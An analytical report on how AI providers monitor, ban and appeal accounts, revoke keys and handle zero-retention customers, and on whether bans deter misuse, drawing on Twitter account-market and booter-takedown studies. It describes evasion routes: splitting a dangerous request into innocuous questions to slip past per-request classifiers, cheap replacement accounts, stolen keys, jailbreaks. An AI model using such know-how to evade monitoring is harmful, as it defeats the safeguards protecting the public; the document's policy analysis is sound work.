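# Account bans, key revocation and abuse monitoring by AI model providers: effects on misuse and costs to independent research

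## How providers monitor, suspend and ban accounts

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies sell access to AI models that run on computers the companies own or rent. Users can open an account and use a chat app such as ChatGPT or Claude, or they can use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. Every API request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. Either way, the text of the request passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can inspect it, keep a copy for a while, and refuse later requests from the same source.

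Abuse monitoring is the automated and human review of prompts, answers and account data for breaches of the provider's rules. Account-level enforcement is action against a user, an organization or a key rather than a single request, and it ranges from a warning to a permanent ban. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first six months of 2026. Providers want to keep out fraudsters, malware authors and government propaganda offices, among others. Independent researchers who probe models for flaws can also face enforcement, since a test of a safeguard and an attack on it may look identical in a log. It is unclear how much misuse the bans prevent and how much research they hinder.

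Providers' power to ban accounts comes from their contracts with users. Anyone who signs up for Claude accepts Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which incorporate the company's usage policy. OpenAI warns in its *Usage policies* (2025) that breaking its rules or circumventing its safeguards "may mean you lose access to our systems". Google reserves the right to suspend or terminate access to its generative AI services, in a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The French company Mistral has a similar clause, also on ConductAtlas, and adds that it may report a user to the authorities.

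### From sign-up to appeal

Opening an account usually takes little more than an email address and, for paid use, a payment card. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits automated sign-ups and stolen or fraudulent payment methods. According to its appeals page, Anthropic can also ban an account solely because the user signed up from a country it does not serve.

Some users must later prove their identity. Anthropic states in *Identity verification on Claude* that it may request ID when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. The user must then present a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card (scans and digital IDs are not accepted) and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying for an organization must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside firm,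 Persona Identities, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic's staff can view them there, for instance when reviewing an appeal. TechRadar reported unease among users about what would happen to the data. Anthropic does not specify what triggers an integrity check, so users cannot tell whether a check is routine or prompted by suspicion.

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced an ID check for organizations that use its API. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that it verifies the organization, not the individual user, which matters a lot when an organization has thousands of users.

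Providers use software to monitor activity on live accounts. Anthropic relies largely on classifiers, which its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes as Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular types of violation. Several can run at once during a conversation. For images, a program computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each upload and compares it with the hashes of known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes largely the same tools, along with blocklists and user reports.

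The consequences of a flag depend on thresholds. OpenAI tells developers that it sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by level of risk. An organization whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels gets an error and a warning email. If these high-risk requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organization's access to the model.

Staff review some, but not always all, of the content that automated systems flag. OpenAI says its team "may review" flagged content, so it may make some decisions without human review. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI escalates it to a longer investigation with structured criteria, and in some cases notifies the police. *Threat Intelligence* describes how a dedicated team at Anthropic investigates real-world misuse. Leads come from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners or public sources.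 Investigators reconstruct what the user did and how, and try to identify them. They then ban the accounts involved and use the findings to improve the classifiers.

Someone who expects a ban has good reason to keep spare accounts, so banning only one of them accomplishes little. Anthropic's policy therefore forbids coordinating malicious activity across several accounts. It also forbids ban evasion, in which a banned user returns through a new, shared, bought or stolen account or key, and it forbids anyone else from giving a banned person access. The policy does not list the signals used to link accounts, presumably because a list would help people avoid them. Obvious candidates are shared payment cards, network addresses, identity documents and near-identical prompts.

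Users may not get an explanation after a sanction. OpenAI promises only that it "may notify you with details and reasons", but its help page for people who have lost access directs them to a notice with the reason and an appeal link, and offers a fallback for anyone who never received the notice. Anthropic's usage policy doesn't promise notice. The company "may warn" a user or go straight to termination.

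Anthropic and OpenAI both take appeals through online forms. Users must be logged in to the banned account to use Anthropic's form, and the company has warned that replies may take longer than normal. OpenAI asks for the user and organization IDs, an explanation of why the decision was wrong, and, if an intruder may have used the account, the dates and the steps taken to secure it. OpenAI says it will reverse its action if an appeal succeeds, but ConductAtlas points out that the company's usage policy gives no timeline or criteria for appeals.

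*Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, suggests how little explanation a banned user may get. The writer saw an error message when logging in on July 9, 2026. In an email, OpenAI said it had detected activity its policies did not permit and had immediately terminated the whole organization's access. The writer appealed the same day and, according to the post's title, was rejected without explanation. The post gives only the user's account, and someone who had broken the rules could have written the same post.

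### Blocked requests and sanctioned accounts

Monitoring systems often block a single request and leave the account open. These request-level blocks are refusals or automatic filters that stop one prompt or one answer. For ChatGPT, OpenAI describes a warning or a blocked reply as the typical response to problematic content, and reserves bans for "egregious behavior" in a very limited set of circumstances. Anthropic tells users that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

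Filters that catch most dangerous requests also catch harmless ones. In *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI says it expects to flag some legitimate security research while it calibrates the system. Blocked requests and account sanctions are still linked, because risky requests add up and, past a threshold, lead to action at the account level. Users cannot easily lower that total by reporting mistakes. OpenAI notes that pressing the thumbs-down button on a wrongly blocked answer sends feedback but does not immediately remove account-level checks.

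Providers can take several measures between a single block and a ban. One of the milder ones is invisible to most users. Anthropic has "enhanced safety filters" in addition to its ordinary ones, and according to a summary on the website CodingMall, it may apply them temporarily to people who repeatedly violate its policies and lift them after a period of few or no violations. The account stays open, but the model refuses more requests. A more severe measure is to withdraw one powerful model and leave the customer with weaker ones, which hurts a business less than closing its account.

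| Sanction | Example | What sets it off | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | OpenAI warns the user and leaves the account open | Prohibited content, attempts to bypass safeguards, API misuse | Email with an appeal link |
| Rate limit | Anthropic may "throttle" access | Suspicion of a violation | No promise of notice |
| Loss of one model | OpenAI stops an organization's access to GPT-5 | Repeated high-risk requests, usually over seven days | Error and warning email |
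| Identity or age check | OpenAI disables the account until the owner completes the check | A missed verification | Instructions, and any deadline, in ChatGPT |
| Temporary suspension | Mistral may suspend an account | Violation of its usage policy | Not in the clause |
| Permanent ban | Google may terminate access to its generative AI services | Violation of its policies | Not in the clause |
| Loss of access for a whole organization | OpenAI may cut off every user of a customer's app | Repeated violations from within the organization | Warning email first, in the GPT-5 procedure |

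Key revocation, which makes an API key stop working, is one of these enforcement steps, but it isn't always a punishment. An owner whose key has been stolen wants it disabled quickly, and OpenAI tells owners who suspect an intruder to "rotate" exposed keys, which means replacing them and disabling the old ones. OpenAI lists misuse of keys by their owner among the reasons for a warning, and sharing keys in violation of its terms among the reasons for closing an account.

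Authority to impose these measures lies mostly with the provider's safety staff (at Anthropic, the Safeguards Team) and the software they run, which can delay, block and warn without human approval. App developers can also block their own customers, and OpenAI presses them to do so.

### Anthropic's revision of October 2026

Anthropic published a new version of its usage policy on October 8, 2026, effective November 12. *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presented most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, but one change in wording is more significant than that suggests. Under the version in force in the spring, which ConductAtlas preserves, Anthropic could act "if we learn that you have violated" the policy. It can now act "if we suspect that you may have violated" it.

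The new wording arguably describes enforcement more accurately, because a classifier can only provide grounds for suspicion and a company that bans millions of accounts cannot establish the facts of each case. But the change weakens the position of innocent users, who could previously argue that Anthropic had not met its own condition for a ban. The new text allows Anthropic to ban a user who has done nothing wrong, and that user has to hope that the appeal reviewer reaches a different conclusion.

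The press paid more attention to another line, which forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Anthropic's stated reason was that it is highly uncertain about the moral status of Claude and other language models. CBS News reported in *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) that the rule covers only "extreme cases", in which users are repeatedly cruel with no discernible purpose. Anthropic excluded ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research.

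*AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) reported that the main tool for enforcing Anthropic's rule against cruelty to Claude is still the model's ability to end an abusive conversation, which the company introduced in August 2025. This closes one chat and leaves the account alone, so it is closer to a request-level block than to a suspension. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, noted that the policy does not explicitly mention banning users for cruelty. A ban is still possible on paper, because the general clause on suspension and termination applies to every rule in the policy. The exclusion for testing and research appears in Anthropic's announcement but not in the one-line rule itself. Kimmins also found it unclear how Anthropic will tell frustration from gratuitous cruelty, which matters to researchers who send a model thousands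 of hostile messages to see how it reacts.

### Acting against one user of a customer's app

Many people use a model without an account with its provider. They talk to a shop's help assistant or a tutoring app whose developer holds the API key, so the provider sees all their requests as coming from one customer. Anthropic's policy counts these end users as users and applies the same rules to them. Enforcing the rules against one of them is harder because the provider does not know who they are.

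OpenAI's safety identifier is a stable code for the end user, typically a hash of an email address or internal user ID, that the developer attaches to each request. It lets OpenAI recognize the same person again without learning their name. If that person's requests look risky, OpenAI may delay the streamed reply while it runs extra checks, and withhold it if the checks fail. After a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks the identifier, and every later GPT-5 request with that code returns an error. OpenAI currently applies these measures to suspicious biological and chemical activity. Developers can also pass the identifier through intermediaries such as Vercel, whose gateway forwards requests to many models.

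User identifiers are optional, but if a developer omits them and OpenAI cannot single out the user behind suspicious cybersecurity activity, it may temporarily revoke access for the entire organization. With identifiers, it may revoke access for only that user, after human review and warnings. OpenAI advertises identifiers to developers as a way to keep one person's misuse from disrupting everyone else. The policy also gives developers a strong reason to police their own customers.

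The method has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the developer's sign-up process, because a blocked user who registers again with a new email address gets a new hash. OpenAI asks developers to prevent this but cannot do it for them. Second, OpenAI states that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a chemistry student blocked by mistake stays blocked under that identifier. The cybersecurity restrictions are less severe, lasting seven days with the option of asking support to restore access sooner.

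### What zero data retention hides

Providers need records to monitor accounts over time. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if needed to comply with the law or prevent harm. These logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. Some customers, including banks and hospitals with confidentiality duties, cannot accept this. With OpenAI's approval, they can use zero data retention, which means that the company does not keep prompts or answers after processing a request and its staff cannot review them.

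Under zero data retention, classifiers still run, but they check each interaction separately. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that this can miss people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. For example, if someone splits a dangerous protocol into forty innocuous laboratory questions, no single question trips a filter and no reviewer can see all forty together. To compensate, OpenAI adds blunter, request-level blocks to its cybersecurity checks for these customers, and may cut off a reply partway through. As an exception to zero retention, OpenAI keeps images it flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and legally required reporting.

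Anthropic has required business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI instead previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which it planned to start rolling out in September. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI a narrow signal giving the category and severity of the suspected misuse, which can be enough to start enforcement.

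If the system works as designed, OpenAI will sometimes penalize a customer over text that no OpenAI employee has read or can read. The customer can then choose to disclose the text in order to appeal, but that is an awkward choice for an organization that sought zero retention because it must keep its data confidential.

### Deterrence, incapacitation and displacement

A ban can reduce misuse by two routes, and it can also merely move it.

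Deterrence occurs when a person does not attempt misuse because they expect to be detected and to lose something. For example, an employee might decide not to ask a chatbot for a fake invoice because the account is in their employer's name. Incapacitation occurs when a ban prevents misuse because the person can no longer use the service, even if they still want to. A teenager who loses an account halfway through writing malware might have no second payment card and be unable to finish the code alone. Displacement occurs when misuse moves to another account, model or provider after enforcement. A scammer whose Claude account is closed might use a competitor's model to write the same fake reviews the next day.

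A single provider will find it hard to tell whether its bans deter misuse, end it or move it elsewhere. People who are deterred leave no record in the provider's logs. On the day of a ban, the provider can't easily distinguish a teenager who will stop from a scammer who will continue on another service, and it may never learn that the scammer did so. Identity checks make it somewhat harder to return after a ban, since a passport is harder to replace than an email address, but only at the provider that requires them.

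Displacement also has a destination where no provider can follow. The developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, for anyone to download. Whoever has the file can run the model on their own hardware. Their prompts never reach the developer, so there is no traffic to monitor, no key to revoke and no log to review, and the developer cannot call back a copy once it is out. Mistral can suspend an account on its own service, but suspension means nothing to a person who has downloaded one of the company's open models. A license may forbid harmful uses, and enforcing it takes a lawsuit against someone the developer would first have to find. (A company that hosts an open model for paying customers can of course ban them from its own servers.)

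In a thread on OpenAI's forum called *Clarifying Content Policy on Discussing Personal Experiences*, someone advised a user worried about moderation to run a model locally, where there is no account to ban. The user had already tried a few local models and complained that nothing their computer could run compared with GPT-4. While such a gap exists, a misuser who loses an account loses access to a better model, even if they can download a free one, though this loss shrinks as free models improve.

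## What theory predicts, and what takedowns on other online services showed

How much a ban achieves depends mostly on how cheaply and quickly the banned person can get another account. In a simple model, let *c* be the cost of obtaining an account, *v* the value its user gets from misusing it for a day, and *h* the rate per day at which the provider bans such accounts. If *h* is constant, an account lasts 1/*h* days on average and yields an average of *v*/*h* before it is banned. Misuse is profitable if this yield exceeds the cost of the account, or equivalently if *v* is greater than *c* × *h*.

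Better detection deters very little while accounts are nearly free. Suppose a spammer buys accounts for $1 and loses each one after ten days on average, so that *h* is 0.1. Accounts then cost the spammer 10 cents a day, and any scheme that earns more than that is worth continuing. If the provider catches accounts twice as fast, the cost rises to only 20 cents a day. If it instead adds an identity check that raises the price of an account to $50, the cost rises to $5 a day.

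Incapacitation depends on one more quantity, the downtime *d* between losing one account and starting on the next. With an illustrative 10-day account life and 1 day of downtime, the user is active 10 days out of every 11 (91% of the time), so the bans prevent only 9% of the misuse. To prevent half of it, the provider would have to catch accounts after one day or make replacement take 10 days. Bans barely interrupt someone who keeps spare accounts ready, because they have almost no downtime.

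The model fits spam and fraud, where people misuse accounts day after day. Other misusers want to finish one task. At the same ban rate, someone who needs 30 days of access can expect about three bans, and so must pay for four accounts and wait three days in total. Someone who needs only one day has a 90% chance of finishing before being banned. For short tasks, most of the protection has to come from blocking individual requests.

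For some threats, a ban's effect is also better measured in time than in money. A person trying to build a weapon may not care about a $1 account but may well give up after two weeks of failed attempts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the effect of bans in time. It describes a hypothetical developer that hires a red team (people who try to get harmful answers past the safeguards) and records how long each success takes. When red-teamers do something that would have led to a ban, the developer lets them continue but adds a penalty to their time. The size of the penalty comes from a separate "ban evaluation", in which another team tries to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Some methods, such as using a stolen identity, are illegal to test, so the developer relies on expert judgment for those.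 It then uses the total time to estimate how many novices would persist. This approach seems right for rare, severe misuse, but the paper only illustrates the method and does not report a measured penalty.

Assuming that *h* stays constant also favors the provider. Monitoring that adds up suspicious requests over weeks depends on the user keeping the same account, as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges about its own proposed defense. A misuser who switches accounts every few days starts each one with a clean record. But the same paper notes that each account needs its own sign-up and perhaps its own payment method, and that the switching may create a pattern the provider can detect. It recommends stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder to get.

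### What a replacement account costs

Getting past the sign-up check on most large platforms costs cents. Platforms commonly ask new users to confirm a phone number by text message, and sellers with large stocks of SIM cards receive that message for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, tracked the daily price of these confirmations for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* lists average prices of 8 US cents for Facebook, 10 for X and Instagram, 11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, and 12 for Amazon.

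These figures cover only the text message, so they are a lower bound on *c*. A working account also needs an email address, an internet address that the platform has not blocked and, for paid AI services, a means of payment.

Older data show how much each sign-up check adds to the price of a fake account. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought about 121,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents. Accounts cost 4.7 cents with a confirmed email address and 3 cents without one. Twitter did not require phone verification at the time, but the same sellers offered Facebook accounts for 10 cents unverified and 45 cents to $1.50 with a verified phone. Phone verification on its own cost 10 to 25 cents in 2013, and it costs roughly the same twelve years later.

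Identity documents should be harder to fake in bulk than phone numbers, but accounts verified with them are also sold. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a security company's survey of account shops, describes a Chinese-language shop that sells TikTok accounts with real-name verification already completed. Another shop sells Google advertising accounts with a high trust rating for £5 to €300. Prices like these would still affect whether spamming is worthwhile for a petty spammer.

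Estimates of *c* tend to be too high when one purchase supports several accounts. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculate the size of this error. If a phone number costs *K* and supports *m* accounts, and each account has other, unshared costs of *e*, an attacker who uses every slot pays *K*/*m* + *e* per account, while the platform estimates *K* + *e*. For example, if a 30-cent number supports five accounts and each account has 5 cents of other costs, the platform's estimate is 35 cents per account and the true cost is 11 cents. Using published phone-verification prices, Maleki and colleagues found that per-account estimates overstate the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

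The same arithmetic applies when a provider makes sign-up more expensive. If the price of the number in the example rises by $10, an honest person with one account pays the full $10, while the attacker pays only $2 more per account. Maleki and colleagues suggest limiting how many accounts each resource can support, since a low enough limit removes the attacker's discount at no expense to a person with one account. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), which studied fake votes on a public ranking of AI models, treats the burden on honest users as less of a problem, because they usually already have an email address and a phone. Both points hold, because a check adds little expense for honest people if it uses something they already own, but is unfair to them if they have to buy something new.

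### Why the same ban rate deters researchers more

An independent safety researcher typically has one account, in their own name, perhaps paid for by a university. The rules forbid them to open another after a ban, and a researcher who wants to publish can hardly break those rules. Their *c* is therefore much more than a sign-up fee, because it includes the abandoned experiment, the weeks spent on an appeal, and possibly colleagues' access if the provider sanctions the whole organization.

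Suppose, again for illustration, that all this comes to $5,000. At the spammer's ban rate of one in ten per day, the research would have to be worth $500 a day to justify the risk, compared with 10 cents a day for the spam. Even if the provider bans researchers a hundred times less often, so that each can expect a ban about once in three years, the researcher's threshold is $5 a day, still fifty times the spammer's. In practice, researchers are probably deterred more than these figures suggest, because most of the benefit from finding a flaw goes to the public. A researcher also has to guess *h* from vague rules, and a cautious one will guess high.

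Not all criminals have a low *c*. A group that has spent months building its tools around one provider will find it hard to move. Whether the account is disposable matters more than whether its holder is a criminal. But people who plan to break the rules can set up disposable accounts in advance, which isn't an option for people who plan to publish under their own names.

Stolen API keys are the extreme case. The thief may have paid nothing for the key, so misuse is worthwhile at any positive *v*, and the threat of losing the key deters nobody. Revoking the key stops the thief from using it, but the penalty falls almost entirely on the owner, who at worst failed to protect the key. The owner gets the bill for the stolen usage, and their software stops working until they install a new key.

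### The base-rate problem

So far the model assumes that the provider bans the right people, which is difficult when misusers are rare, even with a very good detector.

Suppose a service has 1 billion users, of whom 10,000 are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else (all numbers are illustrative). It would flag 9,900 malicious users and about 1 million innocent ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct, so banning everyone it flags would be indefensible.

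If human reviewers then uphold 90% of the correct flags and only 1% of the wrong ones, the provider bans about 8,900 malicious users and 10,000 innocent ones. Even with reviewers this accurate, more than half of the people banned did nothing wrong. At five minutes per flag, reviewing a million flags would take about 42 people a year.

| | Malicious users | Innocent users | Share of correct decisions |
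|---|---|---|---|
| On the service | 10,000 | about 1 billion | |
| Flagged by the detector | 9,900 | about 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Banned after human review | about 8,900 | about 10,000 | 47% |
| Banned if the detector wrongly flags only 0.01% | about 8,900 | about 1,000 | 90% |

The last row shows that reducing false flags does far more good than catching the last 1% of attackers. The risk to an ordinary user is tiny in any case, since ten thousand wrongful bans among a billion people is 1 in 100,000.

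That average understates the risk to innocent people who resemble attackers. Suppose 10,000 of the innocent users are researchers who test safeguards with prompts that look exactly like those of real attackers. The detector flags 99% of them, and the reviewers, who read the same prompts, uphold 90% of those flags. Each researcher therefore has an 89% chance of losing their account, and the provider bans about 8,900 of them. Researchers like these are 1 in 100,000 users but almost a third of all the people the provider bans.

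Real researchers are presumably easier to tell apart from abusers than this. If the detector flagged half of them and the reviewers upheld half of those flags, the provider would ban 2,500, or a quarter of the group. A researcher's risk of being banned would still be 25,000 times an ordinary user's. Human review helps ordinary users because a reviewer can see that a novelist or a chemistry teacher meant no harm. It helps researchers much less, because the reviewer is likely to make the same mistake as the software. The reviewer needs information from outside the conversation, such as who the person is and what they said they would be testing, because reading the prompts more carefully will not fix this.

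Errors can be much rarer when a provider looks for signs of automated registration instead of dangerous content. Thomas and colleagues built a classifier that identified fake Twitter accounts from the pattern of the name, the browser, and the time taken to fill in the registration form, which was a second at most for one seller's software. Twitter used it to suspend several million accounts. The owners of only 0.08% of them asked for reinstatement, and Twitter's staff judged 93% of those requests to be fraudulent. Thomas and colleagues estimated that more than 99.99% of the suspensions were correct, though the true figure could be lower because some innocent users may have left without appealing. The base-rate problem is much milder here because mass-produced accounts are common and show clear signs of automation. An AI provider can expect similar accuracy against account farms, but not when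 judging whether a question about malware comes from a criminal.

### The market in fake Twitter accounts

The Twitter study is also the best direct test of what happens when a platform bans fake accounts in bulk. Before the intervention, sellers kept large stocks of accounts, which were typically 31 days old when sold, and delivered 70% of orders within a day and 90% within three. Twitter's ordinary enforcement eventually caught only 8% of the purchased accounts that lay dormant. In the model, this means any spammer could have a downtime of about zero.

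Twitter then suspended an estimated 95% of the accounts the 27 sellers had registered, including those they had not yet sold. The researchers immediately ordered 14,067 more from the ten sellers they thought had the largest stocks, and 90% of these were already suspended when they arrived. One seller complained that everyone's stock was gone, and another posted a notice that it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts.

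Two weeks later the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, and 54% were dead. Prices had not clearly risen and deliveries were no slower. The list price is misleading here, though. If nine accounts in ten don't work, a buyer needs ten to get one that does, and an account advertised at 4 cents really costs 40. At 54% the real cost is about 9 cents. So the suspension raised *c* roughly tenfold, and most of that increase was gone within a fortnight. (Many sellers promised replacements for 48 hours, so some of the loss would have fallen on them and not on the spammers.)

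Even a price of 40 cents may not have deterred many buyers, because accounts were a small expense in a profitable business. Thomas and colleagues estimated that the sellers earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in a year from Twitter accounts, while spam and fake antivirus software brought in tens of millions of dollars. The study measured the supply of accounts but not the amount of spam after the suspension, so the effect on abuse is unknown.

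The intervention worked as well as it did because Twitter removed the spare accounts at the same time as the active ones. If Twitter had banned only the accounts sending spam, the spammers would have switched to their spare accounts the same day.

### Police action against denial-of-service sellers

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites called booters sell these attacks for a few dollars a month, largely to people with little technical skill, many of them teenagers attacking opponents in online games. Police have been seizing these sites for years. Researchers can count the attacks using honeypots, decoy machines that attackers try to use to amplify their traffic, so the evidence covers the attacks as well as the sites selling them.

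Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), modelled weekly attack numbers from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the seasons and an upward trend. They looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions and compared these with police actions. This method, called an interrupted time series, has no control group, so something else could have caused a given drop. However, differences between countries make the police a plausible cause. After the seizure of a site called Webstresser, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but showed no significant change in Russia. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks more than doubled for four weeks, apparently in revenge.

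In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) used similar methods to study a larger campaign. Police seized the sites of 48 sellers in December 2022 and of 11 sellers in May 2023, nine of whom had also had sites seized in December.

| Action | Date | Fall in attacks | Duration | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its section for booters | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
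| Sentencing in the case of vDOS, a large booter | December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Seizure of Webstresser | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, alongside other events | October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, with three arrests | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
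| Police seize 48 sellers' sites | December 2022 | 20–40% | 6 weeks at most | Vu and colleagues |
| Police seize 11 sellers' sites | May 2023 | No clear effect | None | Vu and colleagues |

The estimates are rough. Attacks often dip around Christmas, so Vu and colleagues treat their December 2022 figure as an upper bound. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues studied the FBI's 2018 operation in *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), using traffic data from an internet exchange and two network operators. They also found only a temporary reduction, and one seller was soon back at a new address.

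The sellers' behavior fits the re-entry model well. Of the 48 that lost their sites in December 2022, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 that lost sites in the second wave returned. The nine of these that had lost a site before typically had a working site one hour after registering a new domain. The takedowns seem to have removed the less committed sellers and given the rest practice in rebuilding quickly.

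But the revived sites had 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, probably because many customers never found the new address or no longer trusted it. Total attacks still returned to their old level within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that customers moved to new sellers or other methods, which would be displacement. The two largest sellers had survived both waves.

Some of the milder measures did surprisingly well. When PayPal closed booters' accounts, vDOS started taking Bitcoin, but only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched, according to research cited by Collier and colleagues. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. During the campaign, attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American ones continued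 to rise.

Collier and colleagues doubt that this was deterrence in the classical sense. They think many newcomers believed that the attacks were more or less legal and learned otherwise from the adverts. If so, the simple model does not account for an important feature of novices, which is that a small obstacle or a clear warning can stop those with no settled plan, even where comparing *v* with *c* × *h* predicts that they will carry on.

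### Bans on social media

Social media bans are the most studied form of account-level enforcement, and they have often reduced harm on the platform that imposed them. After the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, Twitter abruptly removed 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024) followed a panel of more than 500,000 active users before and after the ban, and found that less misinformation circulated afterward. In the panel, the number of people sharing material from the QAnon conspiracy movement fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks. Some of that drop may reflect the news of those weeks, because the ban came so soon after the attack.

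Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023) found in *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* that people banned from Twitter were five times as active on Gettr, a smaller network with looser rules, as a matched group who used both services. A ban can evidently make people more committed to the alternative. When technology companies tried to force Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, offline in 2022, its members moved to Telegram, and the forum itself recovered after a few months (*No Easy Way Out*, 2023).

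These results are compatible, because a banned speaker can post more and still reach fewer people. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) measured attention to banned influencers across the web, not just on the platform that banned them, and found that it fell overall. It compared them with influencers who were banned later, which helps separate the effect of the ban from whatever provoked it.

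The most encouraging results on bans depend on the banned user having an audience. An influencer who moves to Gettr leaves most of their followers behind, but someone who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails has no followers to lose, so AI providers can't expect the same benefit from banning them.

### What carries over to AI services

Several conditions that limited the effect of takedowns elsewhere also hold for AI. Replacement accounts are easy to get where a provider asks only for an email address and a phone number. Banned users can also switch to competing models, as booter customers could switch to surviving booters. Re-entry may be even easier than it was for booter customers, who had to find out where their seller had gone, because ChatGPT stays at the same address after a user is banned.

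AI providers have some advantages over the police. They see every request, unless a customer's data arrangements prevent it, and can close an account within minutes without a court order. They can require payment, and the PayPal episode suggests that losing a convenient way to pay drives away many casual users. They can suspend linked accounts together, as Twitter did, before anyone uses the spare ones. They can also warn people at the moment of a suspicious request, as the search adverts did, though it is unknown whether warnings work as well in a chatbot.

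The effect of a ban also depends on the quality of the substitute. Denial-of-service attacks are much alike, so booter customers lost little by switching services. Free AI models are weaker than the leading ones, so in the theoretical model above, *v* would fall after each ban, though it would hardly change for routine work such as writing scam messages.

All of this is inferred from other services. No controlled or before-and-after study of account bans by an AI provider appears to exist. The closest study is probably *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which examined what people on cybercrime forums wrote about AI tools. After late 2024, they grew frustrated with jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, because these had become hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many said that the Chinese model DeepSeek had lighter safeguards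 than American models. This suggests that safeguards can discourage people but that people also know of alternatives, though the study did not measure bans.

Researchers studying conventional platforms now have datasets such as *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), which covers online activity before and after moderation decisions. Outsiders would find it much harder to build an equivalent for AI because prompts are private, whereas tweets are mostly public and universities can count denial-of-service attacks with their own honeypots. A provider could compare its own users before and after enforcement, but the comparison would miss misuse that moved elsewhere.

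## What the statistics on bans and appeals show

Outsiders cannot count the accounts that AI companies close, so the public depends on the companies' own figures. Anthropic appears to be the only large AI provider that regularly publishes how many accounts it bans, how many owners appeal and how many appeals succeed. The table shows figures from its four half-yearly reports and three ratios calculated from them. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeed.

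| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 3.7 |

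The first three periods are similar, apart from an unexplained 37% drop in bans in early 2025. Then bans rose almost eightfold, to about 63,000 a day. Appeals rose by nearly the same factor, but successful appeals rose 25-fold, so the overturn rate rose from about 3% to almost 11%.

### Possible reasons for the eightfold rise

Anthropic did not explain the increase when it published the 2026 figures. It had expanded its list of grounds for a ban, but too early to account for the increase. In its report for late 2024, and again six months later, Anthropic named only violations of its usage policy. In the report for late 2025, it added violations of its consumer and commercial terms and of its Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use its products, but that report showed only 1.45 million bans. Anthropic may have begun to enforce the region policy in earnest only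 in 2026, though it has not said so.

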